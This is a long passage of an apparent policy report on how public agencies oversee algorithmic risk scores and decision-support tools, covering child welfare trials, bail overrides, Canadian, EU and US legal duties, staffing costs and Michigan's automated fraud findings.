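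The researchers then estimated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone, or if a high score had required an investigation. By these estimates, the teams with the score did better than either alternative. No family went through such a system, because law and practice did not allow it, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the trial's two groups.

### An effect that faded

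*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit, teams could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. The data contain about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one child in one report. Vaithianathan also led the development of Allegheny County's tool.

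The paper reports that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some cases from a formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were small and faded after the first months, even though teams seemed to use the score more often over time. The researchers suggest that workers had either absorbed the tool's predictions or begun to disregard them, and that the tool might also have become less accurate.

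The design is weaker than the paper's summary implies. To isolate the tool's effect, the researchers needed to compare morning and afternoon teams before and after the launch. They say in the summary that they did this, but acknowledge in the discussion of limitations that unreliable time records made it impossible. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same for both. Morning teams may always have investigated more, or received different kinds of reports. The claim that the score reduced investigations therefore depends heavily on statistical adjustments.

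The fading effect still matters because an agency that evaluates a tool only during its launch could mistake a temporary change for a lasting one. Checking again after a year would also show whether staff still understood the score.

The screen's colours may have influenced teams' decisions independently of the calculated risk. Teams investigated more families just above the line between orange ("high") and red ("very high") than just below it, although the calculated risk on either side was almost the same. Most other colour changes had no such effect. If the red label caused the difference, teams gave it more weight than the evidence supports.

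Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider investigating high-scoring cases by default and asking teams to give reasons for exceptions, as Allegheny County does. They argue mainly that the score predicted later removals better than the teams' decisions did. Grimon and Mills, however, found no sign that a compulsory threshold would have improved on the decisions teams made when they could see the score. They disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. A tool built to predict removals will tend to look good when it is tested against removals. Hospital injuries are a more independent test because the agency doesn't decide who gets hurt.

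### When practitioners combine a tool with their own judgment

Interviews with 13 practitioners in British and American children's services offer some clues about why people use the same tool differently. The interviews covered three tools at four sites and lasted about an hour each. Practitioners described how they worked and then talked through three realistic cases. Nine were willing to reconsider a decision in light of the tool's advice without always following it, a practice the interviewer called "artificing". Five largely ignored the tool, and one deferred to it in some situations. The counts exceed 13 because some practitioners fell into more than one group.

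The interviewer identified five conditions that were common among people who combined the tool with their own judgment.

- They understood what data the tool used and what it could and couldn't do.
- They accepted that human judgment has limits, such as a tendency to dismiss a familiar family.
- They thought the tool made their work better, for instance by finding something they might have missed.
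- They could change the tool or at least comment on it.
- The tool usually confirmed what they already expected.

The chance to comment affected how two people used the same British tool, whose data they knew were often out of date. One had complained repeatedly without result. She stopped relying on the tool after it flagged a child as high risk and she learned from a visit to the school that the child had died. The other joined a pilot to improve the data. She used the tool to choose which children to discuss and gave partner organisations two weeks to send current information before each meeting.

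Agreement with one's expectations is a poor reason to trust a tool, and trusting it for that reason resembles the behaviour in Douglas County. Seven of the nine practitioners who combined two sources of judgment still showed signs of bias in the practice cases. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, but practitioners learned that someone had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several said this would make them more cautious. That may be sensible if the earlier mistake revealed a fault in the tool, but some said they would be cautious simply because they were worried.

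These conditions come from interviews with 13 people, so they are suggestions to test. Five were not yet using their tool in everyday work and described what they expected to do. The conditions may also have resulted from use, since someone who relies on a tool has more reason to learn about it. Training did not explain the differences well, because people who had attended the same course varied greatly in how much they understood.

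### Overrides that made decisions worse

Research on bail judges gives stronger reasons to doubt overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although a small minority did better. Albright studied judges in Kentucky, where a risk assessment recommended releasing many defendants without cash bail. The judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk levels. Grimon and Mills cite this research and describe a wider pattern of poor overrides that includes medical decisions.

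These findings conflict with the trial in Colorado less than they seem to. A bail algorithm typically predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another offence, which is close to what the judge has to decide. A child welfare team has to decide whether today's allegation justifies a visit. Its tool predicts something else and lacks the allegation, which the team has read. Staff in Allegheny County likewise used other information when their screens showed scores that were too low. Officials have a better chance of improving on a tool when its prediction differs from what they have to decide or when it lacks an important fact.

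Judges also generally decide alone, whereas the Colorado teams had to decide unanimously, so a caseworker who wanted to depart from the score had to persuade colleagues. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. Group discussion lets someone object to a bad reason, though it doesn't guarantee good ones, as the speculation in Douglas County shows.

### How to tell a useful override from a harmful one

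A supervisor who reviews a single override should look at what the official knew and how it related to the legal question, because one bad outcome does not show that the override was wrong. A team can close a report about a child for good reasons and the child can still get hurt, and a careless decision can turn out well.

The current injury that the Douglas County tool did not account for is a good reason to depart from a low score, because it is specific, staff can check it, and it bears on whether the child is in danger. "Probably because of the alcohol" is a weak reason to dismiss a high score unless the official knows how the tool treats alcohol and why the family's present situation differs. Reviewers should apply the same questions to decisions that follow the score, since a team that never examines the cases where it agrees with the tool will miss the errors they share.

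To detect selective adherence, an agency has to compare override rates across groups for people with similar scores and similar facts. Officials' stated reasons are not enough, because an official can give a plausible reason in every case while scrutinizing one group more closely. A difference in rates justifies reading the files but doesn't prove prejudice, since the groups may differ in something the score leaves out.

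Measuring whether overrides help is harder. Suppose a county finds fewer injuries among high-scoring children whose cases staff closed than among those whose cases they investigated. Staff may have correctly identified the safer families. But the investigations might have prevented some injuries among the investigated children or brought others to a doctor's attention, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

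A better method compares teams that receive similar cases by chance. In a hypothetical example, two teams each get 1,000 high-scoring children through a random rota. Team A closes 400 cases and Team B closes 200. Over the next two years, 50 of Team B's children go to hospital with injuries.

If the number for Team A is also about 50, its extra 200 closures spared families an investigation with no visible rise in injuries. If it is 70, those closures may have come with 20 more injured children, and managers should find out which reasons Team A relied on. They would still need to interpret the result carefully, because the teams might differ in other ways and injuries are rare enough for chance to produce a gap. An agency could make this comparison only if it arranged a random rota before the launch. In the Colorado trial, team membership changed daily and was not random.

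### Training, explanations and accountability

Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that, in his own experiments, people who got direct answers came to rely more on the system over time than people who got help deliberating. This reliance made them less able to notice even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sample sizes or error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. The finding still suggests that an agency should test staff again after months of mostly correct advice, when they may have stopped checking.

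Explanations help less than agencies might expect. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce excessive reliance mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to look for mistakes. A caseworker can quickly compare a wage with the payslip that a program highlights, but she would gain little from a list of the 460 factors behind a risk score in the Douglas County model. Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgment, as happened with the physicians who accepted more wrong answers when the model cited a source.

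The evidence on training is mixed. In the online experiment on child maltreatment screening, practice changed how novices used a score but did not demonstrably improve their decisions. In the Colorado trial, workers practised before the launch on examples in which following the score alone would have been wrong. One was a clear allegation that a child with no history had been sexually abused, and state law required workers to investigate it whatever the score. Because all the workers received this training, the trial can't show how much it contributed to the fall in injuries.

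Accountability might reduce selective adherence. To test this, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed an experiment in which randomly chosen participants are told beforehand that they will have to account for their decisions. Research in psychology supports the idea, but accountability could backfire if officials have to justify only their disagreements with the machine's advice, as in the Polish labour offices. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score".

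These experiments and trials varied access to a score, the kind of advice or the practice that individuals received, while caseloads, supervision and job descriptions stayed the same. None randomised a whole agency's preparation, so they can't show whether an agency that provided training, time and support together would catch more mistakes than one that only installed the software.

A state that plans to introduce a tool in 60 offices could test whether lower caseloads, further practice and regular reviews of accepted advice help staff judge the tool's advice. It could give every office the software and basic training at once, then choose 30 at random to receive these three measures in the first year and the other 30 to receive them a year later. Researchers could give staff in every office the same set of old cases with known errors in the advice, and count the errors they corrected and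 the sound advice they rejected. Because colleagues share managers and habits, researchers would have to compare offices instead of individual officials. A trial with only two teams on each side, like the Milwaukee evaluation, would therefore be too small.

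## Legal duties to prepare in Canada, the European Union and the United States

Canada, the European Union and the United States all require public agencies to train or supervise the people who use certain decision-support tools. The rules differ in which tools they cover and in the consequences for an agency that does nothing. They mostly require that officials receive training and authority, and much less often that those officials can then catch the tool's mistakes.

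### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has had a general framework for automated decisions since April 2019, while Australia's is still only planned. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to most federal departments and covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including tools that only make recommendations. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* likewise includes systems that support decisions. Provinces, which run most social assistance in Canada, make their own rules.

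One senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for compliance. That official must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the tool at one of four levels. The level determines how much training, outside review and human involvement the department must provide. The table gives the main requirements of the 2023 version.

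| Requirement | Level I (little or no impact) | Level II (moderate) | Level III (high) | Level IV (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | Documentation on how the tool works | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
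| Human decision | Not required | Not required | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | Same as level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments must publish the peer review or a plain summary of it before launch, unless they publish the tool's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

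The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* says the changes strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring. The government's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), is more specific, although the adopted wording may differ. Under the draft, everyone who used, managed or made decisions with a tool would receive training suited to their role, even at level I, and the training would recur at level III as well as level IV. At levels III and IV, people would also have to review the tool's output for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override it.

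Under the draft, departments were also to record overrides and complaints and use them to find and correct problems. The Polish ministry recorded overrides too, but counsellors had reason to see this as a check on their own work. Officials are more likely to report disagreement with a tool if the agency uses the record to examine the tool.

Neither the 2023 version nor the draft mentions caseloads or the time an official needs for a review. A department could meet the training requirement by sending every official on a course, even if it gave each of them 200 cases a week.

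### One benefit tool at two levels

Suppose the cleaner whose employer paid two months' wages together had claimed her rent supplement from a Canadian federal department. The department's system recommends granting or refusing each claim, and an official decides. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026) sets out how to score that system.

The department first answers 65 questions about risk, which are worth up to 169 points. In this example, its answers score 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the type of decision, 30 for the impact on claimants and 31 for the data. The total of 96 points is 56.8 percent of the maximum, which falls within Level III (51 to 75 percent). At that level, officials must complete training courses and a person must make the final decision.

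The department then answers 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about how it manages the risks. If it scores at least 62 points (80 percent), it can deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The 96 points fall to 81.6, or 48.3 percent of the maximum, which puts the tool at level II. Under the 2023 version, the department would then have to give its officials only documentation, and it could let the software refuse the cleaner without anyone reading her payslips.

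A project whose score starts between 51 and about 59 percent can drop a level in this way. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does not list training or caseloads among these areas, so a department might well earn the deduction without preparing its officials.

Missing information can lower the score too, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that didn't know how hard it was to reverse a wrongful refusal would score lower than one that knew it was very hard. Departments must repeat the assessment before launch, which should correct some of these answers, and they must publish the final results.

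### Who enforces the directive

The secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees departments' compliance. Under the 2023 version, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure it considered appropriate and federal financial law allowed. The 2024 draft replaced the section on consequences with an instruction for the Chief Information Officer to monitor how departments applied the directive and to recommend improvements.

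Government policies of this kind don't bind the courts, but a judge can consider a breach when deciding whether a decision was reasonable, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*. The cleaner could argue that the official who refused her had never received the required training. She would first have to find this out, then persuade the court that it made the decision unreasonable.

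There does not appear to be a public audit of how well federal departments follow the directive. Ontario has its own AI directive, and an audit there illustrates what a federal one might find. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a service that uses facial recognition to verify people's identity online. The auditors found that the responsible ministry had not addressed gaps in the vendor's test reports, and they called for more testing for bias. An assessment form might not have revealed this problem, because the ministry did have test reports.

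Canada is setting up an agency called Digital Transformation Canada, which will take over some of the secretariat's functions, according to *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026). Those functions may include overseeing departments' compliance with the directive.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of an agency

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems and on the organisations that use them. High-risk uses include deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The Act exempts some tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals. It also generally excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Because people set its points by hand, the Polish profiling program might have fallen outside the Act.

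Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an agency to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This covers most of what an official needs to exercise meaningful discretion. The list does not mention time, but an agency could hardly claim to support officials if it gave them no time to check a case.

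Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. If an official in Germany were handling the cleaner's claim, the supplier would be responsible for providing a screen that let the official reject the recommendation, and the agency would be responsible for making sure the official knew when to reject it.

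The agency also has to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses the system to make decisions about them. Before first use, a public body must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee the system. The agency sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems, which can then compare them with actual practice.

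### Later dates and a different literacy duty

Agencies were originally due to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* reports that EU governments have given final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Agencies may have longer for systems already in use, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

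The Omnibus also revised Article 4, which since February 2025 had required organisations that supply or use AI to take steps to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, whatever the level of risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage organisations to take such steps. That proposal was the starting point for negotiations, so an agency should check the adopted text for its exact duty.

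The change matters most for tools outside the high-risk category, such as a chatbot that helps caseworkers look up general rules. The Commission's proposal kept the separate duty to train people who oversee high-risk systems. But an agency that introduces such a system in early 2027 won't yet have to meet that duty, and by December its officials may already be in the habit of accepting the system's output.

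National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the Act. They can investigate an agency, and an organisation that breaches its duties as a user of a high-risk system can generally be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a benefits office might face a large fine in one country and none in another for the same failure. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for certain systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, though Shumaker notes exceptions. A German benefits office that bought a drafting tool like Nevada's might therefore have to find out which authority supervised the tool.

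### When a person's involvement counts

Agencies in the EU already have a duty under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A country can authorise such decisions by law if the law provides suitable safeguards.

Having an official sign each decision may not be enough for an agency to avoid Article 22. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case concerned private lending, but its reasoning could also apply to a benefits office whose officials nearly always accept a score. Such an office would be in a stronger position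 if its officials checked the files before accepting the scores.

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on this question on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, it divides meaningful human intervention into four parts:

- People. Assessors know enough about AI and consider relevant facts that the algorithm did not use.
- Technology. The screen presents information in context and helps prevent automation bias.
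- Process. Assessors come in at the right time, have a manageable workload and can really override the result.
- Governance. The organisation has written policies, trains its staff and monitors how the arrangement works.

This guidance includes workload, which the AI Act's list omits. The Polish labour offices would have had trouble meeting the guidance. However, it is the regulator's interpretation of Article 22, and a court could interpret the article differently.

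Britain's data protection regulator has taken a similar position under the UK version of the GDPR. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that token involvement is not enough, and that the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, sets a more demanding standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful when active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and as effective when it measurably benefits outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Checking whether decisions have improved takes longer than checking authority and workload, because it requires a comparison like the trials in Colorado.

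The EDPS also warns that people who have the power to override a system may not use it. Officials may fear blame if they reject a recommendation that later proves correct, or feel unqualified to question a complex calculation. In one of the EDPS's examples, described in the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications but, as in Poland, their working conditions often stopped them.

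Where officials rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the organisation should presume the process is automated, as if the tool were operating on its own. An agency could then no longer describe a process as human simply because a person signed at the end, and would have to provide effective oversight that matches the tool's real influence. The EDPS was not offering a legal interpretation, so a claimant can't rely on the presumption as law.

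In a May 2026 checklist, the EDPS (2026) added that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust checks for decisions likely to endanger people's rights. Oversight should also be documented and supported by training and technical safeguards.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can investigate an agency and order it to stop using personal data in a particular process. As with the AI Act, each country decides whether its authority can fine public bodies. People can already complain to the authority or claim compensation in court, before the AI Act's later provisions apply. The EDPS has comparable powers only over EU institutions.

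### American duties that depend on a label

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should govern AI. It requires extra precautions for "high-impact" uses, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* lists the main precautions. Agencies must test the tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor its performance and train its operators. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum also calls for human oversight suited to the use, including people who can step in when something goes wrong.

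These duties apply only if the agency decides that its tool is high-impact. In the lists of AI uses that agencies published for 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs classified 59 percent of its uses as high-impact, the Justice Department 36 percent and the Department of Homeland Security 23 percent. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) named two of nearly 450, neither of them yet in operation. NASA, whose work makes a low count easier to understand, named one of 425.

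HHS had placed four uses in the equivalent categories the year before. At least three were still on its list in 2025, and HHS marked none of them as high-impact. One helps the Office of Refugee Resettlement extract information about parents from government notices on children separated from their families. The memorandum presumed this use to be high-impact, but HHS decided that the tool only extracted data and was not a principal basis for a decision.

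HHS may have been right to remove the label from some of these tools. In 2024 it described one that recommended which reports staff should read first about the safety of released children. A very similar entry in 2025 mentioned extracting data and checking forms, but no ranking. If the department had removed the ranking, that would be a reason to remove the label. But a program that misses a parent's name can also affect what happens next, even if it recommends nothing. FedScoop could not tell whether HHS had misclassified any uses, and the department did not respond to its questions.

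HHS also plans to have generative AI make a "first cut at scoring" scholarship essays, a use it did not list as presumed high-impact. If the software scored 1,000 essays and staff chose the winners from the top 300, the department could say that staff make the decisions, even though the software alone had rejected 700 applicants. HHS has not said that it will work this way, but the example shows how software can make most of the decisions while people keep the final choice.

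The agency therefore decides first whether it must prepare. It has to track its decisions not to treat a presumed high-impact use as one, and OMB and the public can examine its list. Its inspector general may also look into a particular tool, as the Social Security Administration's did with Insight. If a high-impact use did not meet the requirements by early April 2026, the agency was supposed to stop it unless it had obtained a waiver. An agency can avoid this serious consequence by choosing a lower classification.

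The memorandum also covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to Nevada's referees, Allegheny County's call screeners or the state caseworkers who check food assistance. A claimant in Nevada would have to rely on state law or on general guarantees of a fair hearing.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Rules like these may do harm even when agencies follow them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He found two flaws in these policies.

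First, the policies assume that people can notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which most research suggests they can't do reliably. Second, and as a result, a law that permits a doubtful tool on condition that someone oversees it lets the agency adopt the tool without dealing with its faults. The agency and the vendor can then blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong. In the cleaner's case, managers could blame the official for missing the payslips and leave the software sorting income by payment date.

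Green proposed that agencies justify an algorithmic tool in two stages before using it for high-stakes decisions. He did not want to ban algorithms or remove people from decisions.

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It provides evidence that the tool improves officials' decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. If the tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency can't use it, even with a person checking the output.
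2. The agency publishes this justification, and may adopt the tool only after public review and approval.

For the rent supplement tool, the first stage might include a test on old claims with known errors, like the one Nevada could give its referees. If officials missed most of the errors, the agency could not cite their involvement as a safeguard. Canada's system comes closest to the second stage at level IV, where ministers must approve a tool, but this is not the same as approval after public debate.

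The best reply to Green is that oversight can work under some conditions, and that a right to it protects people whose cases nobody foresaw. The results from Allegheny County's faulty scores and the Colorado injury trial support the first point, and complaints about Australia's aged care algorithm support the second. A legislature can't list every unusual case in advance, but it can require review by someone with the power to correct the result.

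Green could accept all of this, because his first stage allows oversight that is supported by evidence. The remaining disagreement is about what an agency should do before it has that evidence. Tests on old cases can't fully reproduce working conditions, and some of the best evidence comes from live use, which his proposal would forbid until the agency had evidence. A small randomised trial with a fixed end date would be a reasonable exception. Officials also make mistakes without software, so an agency that waits for strong evidence may leave claimants with a worse process.

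Public approval is a less reliable safeguard than evidence. Poland's parliament passed the statute that introduced profiling, and a majority might knowingly approve a tool that treats an unpopular group badly. The Polish case only partly tests Green's proposal, because the ministry kept the algorithm secret and had gathered no evidence on whether counsellors could correct it.

His proposal would also need a way to decide which tools are important enough to go through both stages. No legislature could hold a serious debate on each of HHS's nearly 450 uses. If agencies chose the tools themselves, they could avoid public review by describing a tool as preparatory, just as they can now avoid the American requirements. An outside body could choose instead, starting with tools whose mistakes can cause someone to lose a benefit, a home or a child.

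## The tasks and costs of preparation, and what Michigan paid for skipping it

Preparing officials for a decision-support tool mostly takes staff time, which the price of the software doesn't include. Lawyers, analysts and supervisors have work to do before and after the launch, and officials need hours to learn the tool and minutes to check each result. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began issuing computer-generated fraud findings that nobody had checked. It later reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, refunded $20.8 million and settled a lawsuit for another $20 million.

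### Who does the work

The table lists nine tasks in roughly the order an agency would start them. The suggested division of work is based on the cases in Poland, Australia and the United States. In a small agency, one person might do several of these jobs.

| Task | Who does it | What it consumes | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use a tool | Agency head, with frontline officials, analysts and lawyers | Meeting time before any contract | One-off, repeated for major changes |
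| Confirm legal authority | Agency lawyers | Legal advice, perhaps a new rule or statute | One-off, repeated when the law changes |
| Check the data | Analysts and the officials who enter the data | Analysts' time, agreements with other agencies | Both |
| Run a pilot | Frontline officials and an outside evaluator | Handling some cases twice, the evaluator's fee | One-off |
| Change jobs and caseloads | Personnel and frontline managers, with unions | Negotiation, then review time on every case | Mostly recurring |
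| Train officials | Trainers and experienced officials | Hours away from cases | Both |
| Supervise | Supervisors | Reading samples of overrides and acceptances | Recurring |
| Monitor results | Analysts and appeals staff | Time to compare outcomes and trace errors | Recurring |
| Be ready to stop | A named senior official | Staff who can still do the work without the tool | Recurring |

### Deciding whether to use a tool

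Leaders sometimes propose a tool before anyone has identified the problem it would solve. At one American agency, leaders asked for a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. A developer realised the model would produce more referrals than investigators could handle. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) reports this case and offers a way to raise such objections earlier. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues developed it with 32 agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates.

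It contains 132 questions: 52 on the tool's goals and intended use, 38 on law and society, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency will govern the tool. A facilitator picks a topic, invites the people it concerns and selects a manageable set of questions. The group doesn't have to agree. The facilitator records disputes and questions nobody can answer yet, then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks and the main counter-arguments. The agency publishes the report and invites comments.

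One of the questions is what evidence suggests that frontline workers' training is adequate. Allegheny County's early surveys could not have provided that evidence, because they recorded only how well prepared screeners felt. One frontline worker wanted attendance at the meetings to be compulsory, since busy colleagues would otherwise skip them, and thought some workers would speak more freely if they first met separately and wrote down their concerns. The discussions take a modest amount of time, 72 staff hours if 12 people attend three two-hour workshops.

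Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, deal with a later decision, which is whether an agency is ready to use a particular tool on a particular scale. Their framework, Institutional Alignment Readiness, has five dimensions:

- approvals, training and a fit with frontline work
- access to data that represent the people the tool will assess
- qualified reviewers with clear authority to override it
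- money for maintenance after the pilot
- a settled legal basis, including a way for people to contest results.

The assessment places the project at one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot or ready for wider use. It does not produce a score. Doubt about whether the agency may lawfully share the data might stop a project, while a shortage of trainers might only confine it to a pilot. Legara and colleagues want technical staff, compliance experts, frontline operators and an outside reviewer to make the assessment before the pilot and revisit it at each later stage.

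The framework is based on two projects in a large public education system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team had an early model within two months, but needed over six more months to extend data collection to other schools, because it had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud. Before wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see the risk scores, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and a procedure for referring children to qualified staff.

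Neither the framework nor the guidebook has been shown to predict success. Both education projects were still in validation or a limited pilot when Legara and colleagues wrote, so they had no successful launch to compare with a failed one. They say that the cases do not validate the framework and that independent teams should test it elsewhere. Two stalled projects are too little evidence for their claim that each of the five dimensions is necessary. Participants commented on the guidebook's questions and proposed process, but researchers still need to study whether it leads to better decisions.

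In a proper test of readiness assessments, raters would score several dozen projects before launch. Two years later, other evaluators who had not seen the scores would record whether officials still used each tool and caught its errors. *Institutionalizing Predictive AI in Public Administration* (Kim, 2026) gives some indirect support for looking beyond technical accuracy. Officials at a Korean forestry agency used an accurate wildfire forecasting program unevenly, partly because nobody had made clear who was accountable for acting on it. Lasting use depended on procedures, leaders' support and officials' trust. These findings come from surveys and interviews about one system, so they do not show that a readiness assessment would have helped.

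### From legal advice to an off switch

Agency lawyers need to establish whether the law allows the agency to automate a step and whether officials may depart from the result. Australia's health department was still discussing the second question less than two weeks before its new Act took effect. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), an American state breaches federal due process requirements if it cuts human review of unemployment insurance fraud charges.

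Analysts then check whether the records contain the fact the decision depends on. If a person's benefit depends on what they earned each week, a quarterly total isn't enough to calculate it. Officials who work with the records often know about such gaps, so analysts should review a sample of old cases with them before the agency buys anything.

A pilot should measure how many of the tool's errors officials catch and how long a review takes. Officials need their normal caseload during the pilot, since a volunteer with one case will take more care than a colleague with 40. Once managers know the review time, they can set new caseload targets and agree on changes to job descriptions with the unions.

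Training becomes a recurring cost when staff turnover is high. Most case managers at the Milwaukee child welfare agency left within two years, so if the agency had offered a single course at launch, most of the people doing the work would soon have been hired too late to take it. Supervisors also need time to read officials' overrides and a sample of the cases in which officials accepted the tool's result.

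Monitoring is of little use unless someone can act on the results. An agency could decide in advance that a named official will suspend automated findings if judges reverse more than a fifth of those appealed in any month. It would also need enough staff who could go back to deciding cases by hand, and keeping up that skill takes time even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### What agencies have reported spending

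Most published cost figures cover software and outside contracts. Examples are the $1.2 million for Allegheny County's first screening tool, the $2.6 million for Nevada's drafting software, and the $3.4 million that Social Security had spent on Insight by 2019, after years of groundwork.

Recurring staff time is much harder to find in public accounts. Managers who compare only contract prices will miss costs like the time leaders in Milwaukee spent on training and meetings for their agency's own tool.

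Agencies may also put off the groundwork because it brings no quick results. *The Capability-Friction Dynamics* (Najafabadi, Luna-Reyes and DePaula, 2026) describes how short-term political urgency can crowd out basic investment and weaken an agency's abilities over time. The paper's model is conceptual and has not yet been simulated, so it suggests a mechanism without measuring it. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *AI readiness in the public sector*, agencies that buy AI without enough preparation are less likely to use it fully.

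### A staffing calculation

This example uses an invented agency with 200 officials who handle 60,000 cases a year. A new tool saves 30 minutes on each case, or 30,000 hours a year, not counting the time spent checking its results. Each official receives 16 hours of training. The table compares a review that takes five minutes with one that takes 25.

| Hours in the first year | 5-minute review | 25-minute review |
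|---|---|---|
| Saved before review | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Spent on review | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Spent on training | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Net saving | 21,800 | 1,800 |

The first-year saving disappears if each review takes about 27 minutes. Supervision also reduces the saving. If supervisors spend half an hour on each of 3,000 cases, a 5 percent sample, that takes 1,500 hours and reduces the smaller saving to 300. After the first year, training falls from 3,200 hours to 800 a year if 50 officials leave annually and their replacements take the same course. The time spent on review stays the same.

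Suppose the finance department books the full 30,000 hours as savings before the pilot and removes 18 posts. At 1,600 working hours per post, the agency loses 28,800 hours, which leaves 1,200 for review, training and supervision. Training alone needs 3,200. If managers cancel training and supervision, officials have 1.2 minutes to review each case and can keep up only by approving results they have barely read. Their review has become nominal, even though nobody has told them to stop checking and they still have the formal power to override the tool.

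A budget that allows for review can also fail if the review time is a guess. If the agency expects reviews to take five minutes and removes 13 posts, it gives up 20,800 staff hours. After training, 6,000 hours remain, or six minutes per case. That is enough for a five-minute review, but if a proper review takes 25 minutes, officials will be 19 minutes short on every case. The agency can avoid this by timing reviews in the pilot and removing posts only after officials have used the tool for some months.

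### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan automated its unemployment system when money was short. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 percent, and the state cut $3 billion in spending between 2009 and 2011, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency also had a problem with overpayments. Michigan Public (2011) reported a state audit's estimate that mistakes and fraud had cost $260 million.

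In October 2013, the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to replace its 30-year-old mainframe. Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS was designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process. The state's technology department said the system was designed to operate without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

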